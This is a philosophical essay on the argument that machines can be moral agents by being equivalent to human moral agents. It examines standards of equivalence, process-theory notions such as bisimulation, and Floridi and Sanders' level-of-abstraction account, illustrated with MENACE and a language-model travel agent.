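# Can machines be moral agents by being equivalent to human moral agents?

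## What is a moral agent, and how does the argument from equivalence run?

According to the argument from equivalence, a machine is a moral agent if it has features equivalent to those that make human beings moral agents. A moral agent is, roughly, a being whose actions can be judged right or wrong and who, on the standard view, can be held responsible for them. Philosophers have traditionally reserved the term for human beings. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, traces the view that autonomous robots and software are also moral agents to a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Brey credits Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders with developing the view in an influential 2004 article.

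Much of the practical interest in the question concerns blame. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses "responsibility gaps", cases in which it is unclear who, if anyone, deserves praise or blame for what a machine has done. As machines operate more independently, nobody may be able to tell whether human error contributed to a bad outcome. If the machine were a moral agent, it would at least be a candidate for blame.

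### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is a being that can perform actions, but not everything a being does is an action. On Brey's account, an action springs from intentional states, which are mental states directed at something, such as beliefs, desires and fears. John performs an action if he drinks milk because he fears he is dehydrating and believes milk will quench his thirst, but not if he blinks because sand has got into his eye. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents but not trees, since growing leaves is not an act. He also allows for artificial agents, such as a computer that met the criteria for agency, so being manufactured does not exclude a thing by definition.

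Moral agents are a narrower class. Brey finds three features in existing definitions and calls the combination the standard conception. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to keep to moral standards; and it is morally responsible for what it does. For example, someone who finds a wallet may consider what to do with it, judge that handing it to the police is right, and hand it over. The expectation is normative, meaning that people think the finder ought to return the wallet, whether or not they predict that he will. Brey says that responsibility follows from the other two features and usually presupposes free will. Young children, animals and adults who cannot tell right from wrong are not moral agents.

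Himma uses what he reports as the general view, that two capacities are each necessary for moral agency and together sufficient. The first is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which requires at least that one be the direct cause of one's own behaviour. If A injects B with a drug that throws B into an irresistible rage, B has not freely chosen what he does next. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma breaks down into several abilities. A moral agent must understand moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. The agent must also recognise the facts that make a principle apply, such as a loaded gun at somebody's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma then argues that these capacities presuppose consciousness, though the definition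 does not mention it.

The two accounts apply to much the same beings, but Himma lists capacities that belong to the agent, while Brey's second and third features concern the agent's standing among other people, who expect things of it and hold it responsible. This difference matters for machines because anyone who wants to prove that a machine is a moral agent has to argue from its capacities to its responsibility. Starting from the claim that it is responsible would assume most of what needs proving.

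Brey applied his three features to software agents and robots in the published version of his chapter, in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. He was willing to assume that some machines would be capable of moral deliberation. He thought the second feature easy to satisfy, since people need only expect a machine not to act immorally. He thought machines would lack the third, responsibility, because according to the accounts he drew on, artificial agents have no free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. He suggested calling a machine with only the first two features a "quasi-moral agent".

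Other writers would not need the new term, because they use the old one more loosely. Behdadi and Munthe describe the debate as one about artificial entities that can do wrong and "possibly be considered responsible" for it, but writers disagree a good deal about whether moral agency requires responsibility. Floridi and Sanders drop responsibility from the definition. Brey finds their solution unsatisfactory because philosophers have always closely linked moral agency with responsibility. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also bear responsibility, and reserves full moral agency for the latter. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent.

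A moral patient, by contrast, is a being that others can wrong or to which they owe moral concern. Simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are patients without being agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. People speculating about intelligent computers often conflate the two. Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, describe the idea that computers might one day have a kind of intelligence that would make people reluctant to turn them off and ready to hold them responsible for good and evil deeds. People who are reluctant to turn a computer off are treating it as a patient, while those who blame it are treating it as an agent. Most philosophers assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler sees no immediately obvious reason why this must be so and leaves the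 question open. An argument that a machine can deserve blame therefore does not by itself show that switching it off would wrong it.

### What people mean when they call an artefact an agent

Engineers and sociologists apply the word "agent" to many things that nobody would blame. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, in a later chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's volume, distinguish three senses. In the first, an artefact is an agent because it helps cause what happens, as a playpen does when it helps parents keep a child safe. In the second, an artefact acts on someone's behalf, as a traffic light does for the authorities when it replaces a police officer at a crossroads. The third is autonomous agency, the ability to think, decide and act accordingly, which the person who returns the wallet has.

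Johnson and Noorman accept the first two senses for artefacts, but limit the second to delegating tasks without responsibility. An author who hires a literary agent delegates a task and some responsibility, since the agent will use her own judgement in negotiations and must answer for it afterwards. An authority that installs a traffic light delegates only a task. The light may do the same job as a police officer, but on Johnson and Noorman's view the two are not morally the same. Similarly, when a clock runs backwards, people say that it is broken and do not accuse it of irresponsibility.

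Autonomy also has two senses, and much of the trouble in the debate comes from confusing them. Engineering autonomy is the ability to operate without direct human control. Johnson's refrigerator has it because its thermostat keeps the temperature steady without her doing anything, although it still depends on the power company's staff for electricity. Moral autonomy is the ability to choose freely how to act. The finder of the wallet has it if he was free to keep the money. Johnson and Noorman hold that moral autonomy makes morality possible, because "ought" implies "can", and so rules about what a being should do make no sense for a being that cannot choose. The refrigerator's independence has no bearing on whether it can choose. Tollon accepts that the two senses differ but would rather not base moral agency on moral autonomy, because he thinks doing so burdens the discussion with old and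 perhaps intractable disputes about free will.

James Moor, a philosopher of computing, summarised his ranking of machines by ethical ability in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The lowest category is ethical-impact agents, such as robot jockeys, whose actions have ethical consequences. Implicit ethical agents, such as a safe autopilot, react automatically to given situations in ethically suitable ways. Explicit ethical agents have general principles and adjust them to the situation. An example might be a program that uses formal methods to estimate which action has the greatest utility. Full ethical agents make ethical judgements across a wide variety of situations and can usually justify them. Moor's example is the average adult human.

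Only the highest of Moor's categories matches the standard conception of a moral agent. An explicit ethical agent holds and applies principles, so it might have part of Himma's second capacity, but it could still lack free choice altogether. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues, against Moor, that machines in the lower categories are not agents at all. The categories are also not a forecast of how machines will develop. Semler discusses similar scales, some of which run from speed bumps to human beings, and doubts that technical progress alone moves an artefact along them. She borrows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's comparison that learning to climb higher trees is no reason to expect to reach the moon.

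### The argument

The argument from equivalence concerns the top rung of Moor's ladder and the third of Johnson and Noorman's senses. It runs as follows.

1. Human beings are moral agents in virtue of having certain features, F.
2. Machine M has features equivalent to F.
3. Whatever is equivalent to F in the relevant way grounds moral agency too.
4. Therefore, M is a moral agent.

The numbered steps are a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one writer. The closest statement of the argument in Johnson and Noorman comes from critics, who attribute a similar view to people who believe deeply in a computational model of the mind. On this view, if a machine's moral autonomy were equivalent to a human being's, that would justify calling the machine a moral agent.

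Several philosophers have made arguments of this kind, with different candidates for F. Daniel Dennett, in an essay on HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, argued that a machine could in principle be a proper target of blame if it had beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. John Sullins argued that a robot is a moral agent when it is significantly independent of its makers and its behaviour makes sense only if observers credit it with intentions and a grasp of its responsibilities. The legal theorist Jaap Hage drew an analogy between humans and autonomous programs, and concluded that if people can hold humans responsible, they can in principle hold such programs responsible too. Floridi and Sanders count a system as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a suitable level of abstraction, meaning under a description that uses only a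 chosen set of observable features. They fit the pattern least well because they revise the list of features that make anyone a moral agent, while the others mostly try to show that a machine could satisfy something like the old list.

What the conclusion shows depends on which machine M is. If M is a machine that someone might conceivably build, the argument shows at most that machines *could* be moral agents. To conclude that they *will* be, one also needs a prediction that somebody will build such a machine, and to conclude that some *already* are, one needs evidence about a particular existing system. One can consistently accept the first claim and reject the last, as Semler does. She holds that machines can be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones lack mental states and show only minimal moral competence. Her thesis dates from January 2025, and its verdict on existing systems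 covers the language models and reinforcement-learning systems of that time. Premise 2 would need to be reassessed for a newer system, but her claim about what is possible in principle does not depend on which systems exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that nothing may currently fit the stronger notions of an artificial moral agent.

Even if premise 2 is false for some machine, that machine might still be a moral agent. In the argument, F or its equivalent is sufficient for moral agency, but there might be other ways to qualify. Semler warns against assuming that whatever is sufficient in the human case is necessary in every case.

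Premise 1 is fairly uncontroversial in its bare form. A few sceptics about responsibility deny that even ordinary adults are moral agents, but most of the disagreement is about what belongs in F. Premise 2 is a claim about a machine, and nobody can assess it without knowing what would count as equivalent. The dispute over the argument is therefore largely about premise 3.

The best reason for accepting premise 3 is that rejecting it looks arbitrary. Semler argues that if people count humans as moral agents because they meet certain criteria, they cannot consistently exclude a non-human that meets the same criteria. Requiring moral agents to be human, without giving a further reason, would be no better than requiring them to have two eyes. This principle is hard to deny, but it covers only machines that meet the *same* criteria, whereas premise 3 also covers machines whose features are different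 from ours and merely equivalent to them. A defender of the premise therefore also has to show that the differences do not matter morally.

How much a defender of the argument must show depends on how strictly we read "equivalent". If doing the same job is enough, the traffic light has something equivalent to what the police officer has for directing traffic. Premise 3 is then plainly false, because the light is not a moral agent. If equivalence requires an exact match with a human being, including biology, premise 3 is trivially true but no machine satisfies premise 2. The defender needs a standard between these two and must use it in both premises. The argument would fail if it used the loose standard to show that a machine satisfies premise 2 and the strict one to make premise 3 plausible.

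Johnson and Noorman suspect something close to this. They accept comparing machines with human agents as a way of understanding the machines, but they object to treating the comparison as grounds for giving machines a moral status, especially when nobody yet knows how the machines in question would work. They add that a computer could produce only a simulation of human moral autonomy. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether a computer could be a moral agent, because some simulations also do the thing they simulate. A computer that simulates adding two numbers really adds them, although a simulated storm produces no rain. Anyone who accepts premise 3 for a computer program assumes that moral agency is like addition in this respect.

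## What could "equivalent" mean?

If moral agency is like addition, some differences between a machine and a human being do not matter to it. Which differences these are depends on what has to stay the same. Writers on machine morality have used at least five standards of equivalence: the same physical kind, the same conscious states, the same functional organisation, the same behaviour, and the same task or social role.

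### Physical kind and conscious states

To be of the same physical kind as a human being, a machine would have to be made of the same sort of material, perhaps living cells with human DNA. It could have any abilities, beliefs and conduct. Premise 3 requires equivalence to guarantee moral agency, but being of the same physical kind does not guarantee it. A newborn baby is of the same physical kind as its parents and is not a moral agent. Philosophers who care about physical kind therefore use it mainly to exclude machines from moral agency.

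In his Stellenbosch master's thesis, *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) describes what he calls the Carbonist account of agency. It holds that a real agent can grasp its reasons from the first-person point of view, that this takes consciousness, and that only carbon-based creatures are conscious. Tollon objects that the account assumes the last claim, so that only their material separates "real" agents from "pseudo" agents. Without that claim, the account requires conscious states, which a machine made of something else might have.

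On that standard, a machine would have to have the kinds of experiences that human agents have, such as awareness of its own reasons or guilt at having lied. It could be made of different material. It could also behave differently, since a completely paralysed person may feel the same guilt as someone who can apologise. Tollon doubts that agency requires such experiences. People drive cars and ride bicycles without consciously planning each movement, and he thinks a consciousness requirement would wrongly deny that these are human actions. These examples give his view less support than he wants, because a cyclist who gives no thought to her pedalling usually still knows that she is riding and why.

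He also worries about evidence. We think we have attributed the right mental state to someone when it helps us predict what she will do, but the prediction would succeed just as well if no experience accompanied that state. This makes it hard to check whether a machine meets the standard, but it does not show that the standard is wrong.

### Functional organisation and behaviour

Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. For example, seeing somebody load a gun causes a woman to believe that it is loaded. This belief and her wish not to hurt anyone cause her to point it at the ground. A functionally equivalent machine would have an internal state, of any physical makeup, that is caused by the same sort of sight and combines with the machine's other states to cause the same behaviour.

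This standard owes much of its appeal to multiple realisability, the thesis that physically different systems can have the same mental state. A thermostat can use a bending metal strip or an electronic sensor and still be a thermostat. Philosophers of mind often use the example of pain. Octopuses have nervous systems very unlike ours, yet it seems possible that they feel pain. If they do, pain cannot be identical with a particular state of the human brain.

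Multiple realisability answers the objection that a machine is made of the wrong stuff, but it doesn't establish premise 3. The thesis might be true of beliefs and false of experiences. Even for beliefs, it doesn't specify in how much detail a machine's organisation has to match a human's. A simple program could probably reproduce the woman's handling of the gun if we describe it in three or four steps, but only a human brain or an extremely faithful copy of one could reproduce it down to the timing of every nerve impulse.

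Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if they act alike across a stated range of tests, whatever their internal states. Two calculators can behave alike when multiplying 7 by 8 even if one uses repeated addition and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), a paper on large language models, proposes a similar standard for moral competence, which a system meets by reliably approximating how a human moral agent would act. This includes responding to morally relevant factors, being open to revision and giving people satisfactory explanations. The paper's ten criteria measure how reliably the system behaves and leave out the structure of any inner deliberation. They are meant for deciding whether a system is fit for use in morally significant situations, and the paper explicitly sets aside whether such a system is a moral agent.

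The word "functional" is ambiguous here. *Black Box Deployed* classifies moral competence as a functional property, which in that paper means a property of behaviour. When Tollon writes that two things do the same job "in a functional sense", he is referring to the task they perform. Neither use implies anything about the causal roles of internal states.

### Tasks and social roles

Two things are equivalent in task if they bring about the same result in the setting where people use them. The traffic light and the police officer are equivalent in this sense because both get vehicles to cross the junction in turn. Everything else about them may differ, including how they would behave in unusual cases. An officer can wave an ambulance through, or hold everyone back because a child has run into the road, while an ordinary light keeps to its cycle. So they are not even behaviourally equivalent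 once the tests go beyond the routine task.

Brey uses speed bumps to illustrate another difference. People can influence a speed bump only physically, by building, altering or removing it, but they can also reason with a human being or threaten him. Brey suggests the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome. A speed bump and a traffic controller are both moral factors, since both get people to drive safely. The term describes what they have in common without classing the speed bump as a moral agent.

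Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, develop this point by distinguishing scientific models from operational ones. As Tollon reports the distinction, scientists test a scientific model against the world, and it is a good model of a physical system only if it accurately represents what happens in that system. Designers of an operational model want the greatest utility within certain constraints, and the model need not represent any natural process.

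Tollon gives the example of a trading bot, which achieves the same end as a stockbroker when it sells a client's shares. The bot's owner enters a few parameters and wants as much profit as possible, and the bot does not need to model human thinking to produce it. Such programs are often meant to do better than humans, typically at decisions that involve complex mathematical relationships between many variables.

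Johnson and Miller refuse to reduce morality to functionality, so they conclude that operational models, which match humans only in the function of the task, are not moral agents. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on equivalence of task, because a bot's profits are no evidence that anything inside it resembles a broker's judgement. But it does not rule out a machine built as a scientific model of human moral thinking, which could be tested to see whether it finds the same dilemmas hard and changes its mind for the same reasons as people do. Defenders who appeal to functional organisation have something like this in mind. Johnson and Miller may want to reject such a machine too, but they would need a further argument, because its likeness to a human being would go beyond the job it does.

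A social role involves more than a task. A police officer, for example, has authority over drivers and must answer for her mistakes. A society might decide to give some machine the same authority and hold it to account. Johnson and Noorman think the suggestion that machines might have moral autonomy is misconceived, but they accept that the status of humans and things can change. Even so, a defender of the argument could not cite the machine's new role as evidence, because the defender must still prove, among other things, that the machine can properly be held to account.

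Sameness of functional organisation is the strictest of these three standards, followed by sameness of behaviour and then sameness of task. Two systems with the same functional organisation, including their inputs and outputs, behave in the same way, and two systems that behave in the same way under all the relevant tests can do the same job. The reverse does not hold, as the two calculators and the traffic light show. Conscious states have no agreed place in this ordering, because philosophers dispute whether a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious person would itself be conscious.

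### Equivalence relative to a set of observables

All five standards have the same form, which some notation from computer science can make exact. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) define an observable as a variable with a stated range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For a traffic light in Rome, colour might be an observable with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it needs a fourth value, because red and amber light up together for part of the cycle. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi and Sanders also base their theory of agency on this notion.

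An observable can be something that nobody can perceive or measure. "Has experiences", with the values yes and no, could therefore count as one, although it may be hard to find out which value a machine has.

Two systems are equivalent relative to a set of observables O if they have the same value for every observable in O. This relation sorts systems into classes of equivalent systems, with each system in exactly one class.

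Adding an observable to O can split classes but never merge them. Systems that agreed before may differ on the new observable, while those that disagreed still do, because the observable on which they differed is still in the set. For example, two red lights with slightly different wavelengths are in the same class if we record only colour, but in different classes if we also record wavelength. A red light and a green one are in different classes either way.

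The rule applies to adding observables, not to replacing one set with another. Floridi and Sanders point out that wine tasters and wine buyers need different observables. A taster may record colour and acidity, and a buyer may record region and price. Two bottles can be alike for the taster but different for the buyer, or the other way round, so neither set is a more detailed version of the other. Physical kind and behaviour are related in the same way. A baby and an adult are the same physical kind but behave differently, while an adult and a convincing android might behave alike but differ in physical kind.

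The equivalence of a machine and a human being relative to O does not by itself show anything about moral agency. By premise 2, the machine agrees with some human moral agent on everything in O, so the two are in the same class. The argument also needs premise 3, that no class contains both moral agents and things that are not moral agents. A single counterexample refutes premise 3 for a given O. If O contains only the signals that drivers receive on an ordinary day, the officer and the traffic light are a counterexample.

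A defender can respond by adding observables to O. If moral agency never differs within the classes of one set of observables, it never differs within the classes of a larger set that includes the first. Adding observables can therefore only make premise 3 safer, but it also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy.

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue against Floridi and Sanders by describing artificial agents in more detail. The designer of an artificial agent can see the table that controls it. If the agent cannot modify this table, the designer can tell it apart from a human being even if users cannot, and Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent. However, fingerprints also distinguish every person from every other, and nobody thinks that they affect who is a moral agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore also need a reason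 why an unmodifiable table matters morally. One possible reason is that an agent with such a table could never learn to act better.

### Why "similar enough" is not equivalence

People who compare machines with human beings seldom find exact agreement on anything interesting. Human beings differ among themselves, and *Black Box Deployed* requires only that a system approximate human conduct. A defender might therefore replace "the same values" with "values that are close enough". But closeness, unlike equality, is not transitive, because A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C.

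Suppose we could score systems from 0 to 100 for their sensitivity to moral reasons, and that two systems count as similar enough if their scores differ by no more than 1. A competent adult scores 100, a thermostat scores 0, and 99 other systems fall between them, one at each whole-number score. Each system is similar enough to its neighbours. If anything similar enough to a moral agent is itself a moral agent, then the system at 99 is one because the adult is, the system at 98 is one because the system at 99 is, and so on down to the thermostat.

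One can block this chain by comparing every system directly with the adult, never with another machine that has already qualified. With a tolerance of 10 points, systems that score 90 or more would be moral agents and the thermostat would not. But similarity cannot explain why a system can fall 10 points short and still be a moral agent, but not 11. The explanation would have to come from an account of what moral agents need to be able to do, and with such an account one could assess the machine without comparing it to the adult.

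A definition of agency can also group thermostats with human beings without any chain. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) discusses a technical definition from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines with moral capacities, and concedes that it applies to both. Humans and thermostats match exactly under this definition because it mentions so few features that they share them all. The paper defends the definition as useful for designing artificial agents, and adds that comparing such agents with human moral agents takes the debate beyond engineering and into ethics.

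### An example: the same sequences with different options

Even with exact agreement, "the same behaviour" can mean several things. Computer scientists often describe a process as a transition system, which is a set of states with arrows between them labelled with actions. A trace is any sequence of actions the process can perform from its starting state, and two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same traces.

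Consider two processes, P and Q. P does a and may then do either b or c. Q can do a in two ways, one of which allows only b afterwards and the other only c. With a dot for "then" and a plus sign for "or", they look like this:

P = a.(b + c)

Q = a.b + a.c

Both processes can do a and then b, or a and then c, and neither can do anything else except stop early, so they are trace equivalent. *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems* uses a pair like this to explain why specialists usually consider trace equivalence too coarse. *Web Services*, a paper that applies the same methods to online services, gives an everyday example where a is buying a ticket for a match, b is using it and c is changing it. In one process, the ticket can still be either used or changed after the purchase, while in the other, the purchase determines which of the two is possible.

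Bisimulation is a stricter standard that accounts for such differences. As *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) explains, bisimilar processes must have the same traces, and choices between possibilities must occur at the same stages. More exactly, two processes are bisimilar if we can match their states, beginning with the two starting states, so that whenever one of two matched states allows an action, the other allows the same action and the states that follow also match.

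P and Q fail this test, so they are not bisimilar. Suppose Q does *a* in the way that allows only *b* afterwards. P has only one way of doing *a*, so the state P reaches would have to match the state Q has reached. But these states don't match, because P can now do *c* and Q cannot.

The theory of processes has nothing to do with morality, but the example can be given a moral reading as an illustration. Let a stand for receiving a request for information, b for telling the truth and c for lying. P and Q can produce the same two records, a request followed by the truth or a request followed by a lie. After receiving the request, P can still tell the truth, even on an occasion when it goes on to lie, whereas Q can no longer do so if it received the request in the way that leads to a lie. Many people think that a liar deserves blame only if she could have told the truth instead. The records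 alone do not show whether a system meets that condition when it answers.

An examiner who can interfere with the processes could learn more by making the request and then blocking the truthful answer. P would always be able to continue by lying, while Q would sometimes get stuck. Failures equivalence, a standard from computer science, takes account of what a process can refuse to do, so it distinguishes P from Q. *Model-Checking Process Equivalences* (2012) places it in a hierarchy of many standards, from finite trace equivalence, the coarsest, to bisimulation, the finest.

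Blocking actions does not reveal every difference. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2020) gives the example of a.(b.c + b.d) and a.b.c + a.b.d. The choice between c and d occurs at b in the first process and at a in the second. After a, both processes can do only b, so an examiner who blocks actions gets the same results from each. She could tell them apart if she could copy a process just after a and run the copies separately. Copies of the first process could end differently, whereas all copies from a single run of the second would end the same way. Researchers can often copy a program mid-run, but not a person, so they could not use this test to show that a machine and a human being have the same options.

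Two systems with matching records may also behave differently in new surroundings. The same paper shows that two processes can be failures equivalent, and therefore trace equivalent, yet produce different traces when placed in the same larger system with time-outs. So a machine that matches a person in every test of a certain kind might still behave differently from her once both work inside an institution.

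Bisimulation would still not show that a system has free choice. The two arrows after a in the description of P mean only that the description does not settle which action comes next. Chance might settle it, or the person making the request, or some feature that the description omits. Floridi and Sanders illustrate the last possibility with someone who watches a chess game but sees only which column each piece is in. To this viewer, whether a move captures a piece seems random, although someone who can see the whole board knows exactly why each capture happens. Similarly, P's two options might turn out to be one if we added the right observable.

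## How can a machine count as a moral agent at a chosen level of abstraction?

A system can appear to have different options when we add an observable to our description of it, so what we judge the system to be may depend on the description we start from. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that whether something is an agent, and therefore whether it is a moral agent, depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. They conclude that there can be moral agents without free will, mental states or responsibility, and call this "mind-less morality". Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restates the theory and defends it against objections.

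### Choosing the level first

Floridi thinks people disagree about what an agent is because they try to define agency without first choosing their observables. He models his approach on Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence. Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation, and asked how well a machine would have to do in it, rather than defining intelligence. Floridi and Sanders compare this with a driving test, which society uses to identify acceptable drivers instead of defining them in terms of eyesight, reaction time and coordination.

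The method begins by choosing observables, such as the colours of the four traffic lights at a junction. The next step is to state which combinations of values can occur, which Floridi and Sanders call the system's behaviour at that level. If the lights are working properly, they cannot all be green, although the list of observables alone does not rule this out.

We can describe change by treating each combination of values as a state and each change from one state to another as a transition. A transition is external if it responds to something in the environment, and internal otherwise. For example, the transition is external when the light turns red because a pedestrian pressed a button, and internal when a timer inside the light turns it green again. The transition rule specifies how the system passes from one state to the next, as seen at the chosen level.

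Whether a transition is internal can also depend on the level of abstraction. Floridi imagines a thermostat that changes colour when its surroundings change. To an observer who records only its colour, it changes without any input, so the transitions are internal. If the observer also records the surroundings, the same transitions are external.

### The three criteria

Floridi starts from a very coarse level of abstraction, at which an agent is any system that affects the environment it is part of. An earthquake would qualify, so he adds observables for three more features.

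- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to anything, so it has internal transitions and at least two states.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules, so that it seems to learn from experience.

"Autonomy" here is closer to engineering autonomy than to moral autonomy. It requires internal transitions and implies nothing about free choice.

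Floridi shows what each criterion excludes by classifying several things as they would appear in 30 seconds of video. One of these, the "juggernaut", is a massive vehicle that crushes whatever is in its path.

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
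| Juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the human being meets all three criteria, and so counts as an agent at this level. Some entries are debatable, since it is hard to see how half a minute of film could show a solar system adapting. Others would change at a different level. A rock erodes over centuries, so it is interactive if we record long-term effects. According to Floridi and Sanders, the pendulum appears autonomous but not adaptable if we leave out gravity and air resistance, and it becomes adaptable once we include air resistance.

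### MENACE, the matchbox machine

Floridi's most detailed example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie described in 1961. MENACE plays O and moves first. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may have to move from, counting symmetrical positions as one. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for legal moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

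After the game, the operator adjusts every box he used. If MENACE lost, he removes the bead he drew from each box. If the game was a draw, he puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if MENACE won, he puts it back with three more. Suppose the opening box contains two beads each for the corner, the side and the centre, so MENACE starts in a corner with probability 1/3. If it starts there and wins, five of the nine beads are corner beads, and the probability rises to 5/9. If it starts there and loses, one of the five is a corner bead, and the probability falls to 1/5. After enough games, MENACE never loses.

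Floridi considers MENACE at three levels. At the single-game level, an observer sees the board after each move and the result of one game. MENACE is interactive because it and its opponent respond to each other's moves. Floridi also counts it as autonomous because the position on the board does not determine its next move. This is a generous reading of the definition of autonomy, since MENACE moves only at the start of a game or in reply to its opponent. MENACE is not adaptable at this level, because one game cannot reveal any change in how it selects its moves.

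At the tournament level, the observer sees a long series of games but still cannot see the beads. MENACE loses less and less often, and standard statistical tests would show that it has changed how it selects moves. Its transition rule appears to change as a result of its games. It is therefore adaptable as well as interactive and autonomous, which makes it an agent.

At the system level, the observer also sees the beads and the operator's manual. Let n(b, m) be the number of beads for move m in the box for position b, and let N(b) be the total number of beads in that box. The probability that MENACE plays m in position b is

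P(m | b) = n(b, m) / N(b)

At the tournament level, n is hidden, so the observer sees only that P(m | b) differs between the tenth game and the thousandth, and records a change of rule. At the system level, n is part of the machine's state. The machine follows the same rule in every game, drawing a bead at random from the box that matches the board and adjusting the boxes after the game. Only the state changes, so at this level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

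Adding detail therefore does not consistently make a system more or less of an agent. MENACE becomes an agent when we add the observables of the tournament and stops being one when we add the beads and the manual.

Floridi is not entirely consistent about the last step. He says adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state and we can observe them there. MENACE at the system level seems to fit this description, yet he denies that it is adaptable.

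He thinks different levels suit different purposes. Most people who buy software cannot read its code, so a level that hides the code suits them. At that level, software that learns is an agent. He accepts that anyone who chooses a level must justify the purpose they chose it for. Grodzinsky and colleagues would instead rely on what the designer can see.

### An illustration: a language-model agent

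We can apply the same analysis to a present-day system, the language-model agent, although this example does not come from Floridi or Sanders. A language-model agent is a program that passes text to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching the web or sending an email. Suppose an office uses one to book travel. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay fixed. But the program can write notes in a memory file, which it adds to the model's input at the start of every task.

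At the single-task level, we see one request and everything the program does until it has booked the trip. The program is interactive, because it answers the traveller and exchanges data with airlines' websites. It is also autonomous, because it goes through many steps without further instructions, which may include checking a hotel's cancellation policy. But we cannot tell from one task whether experience changes how it books trips, so it is not adaptable at this level.

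At the level of many tasks, we see several months of bookings but not the memory file or the weights. In March, the program books the cheapest flight, which leaves at 5 a.m., and the traveller complains. In April, it responds to the same request by booking a later flight that costs £40 more. The complaint appears to have changed the rule that connects requests with bookings. At this level, the program is adaptable and counts as an agent.

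At the system level, we also see the weights and the memory file, which since March has contained a note that this traveller dislikes early flights. If x is the request, m the memory file and w the weights, the probability of an action a is

P(a) = f(a; x, m, w)

Between March and April, m changed, but f and w did not. The apparently new rule is the old rule applied to a new state. So the program is not adaptable at this level and is not an agent.

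Retraining the model would not change this result. It would alter the weights, w, but w is also part of the state at a level of abstraction that includes the weights and the training procedure. For Floridi's purposes, whether the observer can see where the system stores what it has learnt therefore matters more than whether the weights are fixed. A user who can open the memory file can already observe part of what the system level includes.

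### From agents to moral agents

MENACE is an agent during a tournament, but its moves ordinarily have no moral consequences. Floridi calls an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and he calls an agent a moral agent if it is capable of such actions. By this test, the travel program is a moral agent at the level of many tasks if, for example, it could leave somebody stranded abroad.

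In his book, Floridi explains good and evil in terms of "metaphysical entropy", which is roughly the destruction or impoverishment of things considered as information. One could accept his criterion for moral agents but hold a different view of good and evil. The criterion also leaves open whether we should judge an action by its results or by the intentions behind it.

Floridi illustrates the criterion with two entities, H and W, which an observer watches through a hospital's security camera. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the room temperature using old and new information, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked, so both are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. H then kills the patient, while W cures her. Each could have acted differently, and neither was simply following predetermined instructions. He concludes that both are moral agents.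 One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent, but the observer cannot tell which is which at the chosen level of abstraction.

In this example, premise 2 of the argument from equivalence is true by stipulation, because H and W agree on the observables Floridi has chosen. Premise 3 remains open, since the human in the story might be a moral agent because of something the camera does not record. In defence, Floridi challenges his critics to say what is missing. They cannot reject the level of abstraction merely because it makes some machines moral agents, since that is the conclusion in dispute.

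### Morality as a threshold

Whether a moral agent is good or evil is a separate question, which Floridi answers with a threshold function. The function takes the values of all the observables at a given level of abstraction and returns a number. People agree in advance on a maximum, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good at that level if the number never exceeds the tolerance, and morally evil if one of its actions raises the number above it.

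One of Floridi's examples is a hospital thermostat that monitors how well the patients are. Suppose there are two patients, whose well-being the staff score from 0 to 10, and the desired score is 8 for each. If their actual scores are a and b, the threshold function could be the distance between the actual and desired scores:

d = √((8 − a)² + (8 − b)²)

Suppose the tolerance is 3. If the patients score 7 and 6, d is √5, or about 2.2, so the thermostat is within the tolerance. Scores of 5 and 4 give a d of 5, which means the thermostat has failed, even if both patients recover an hour later.

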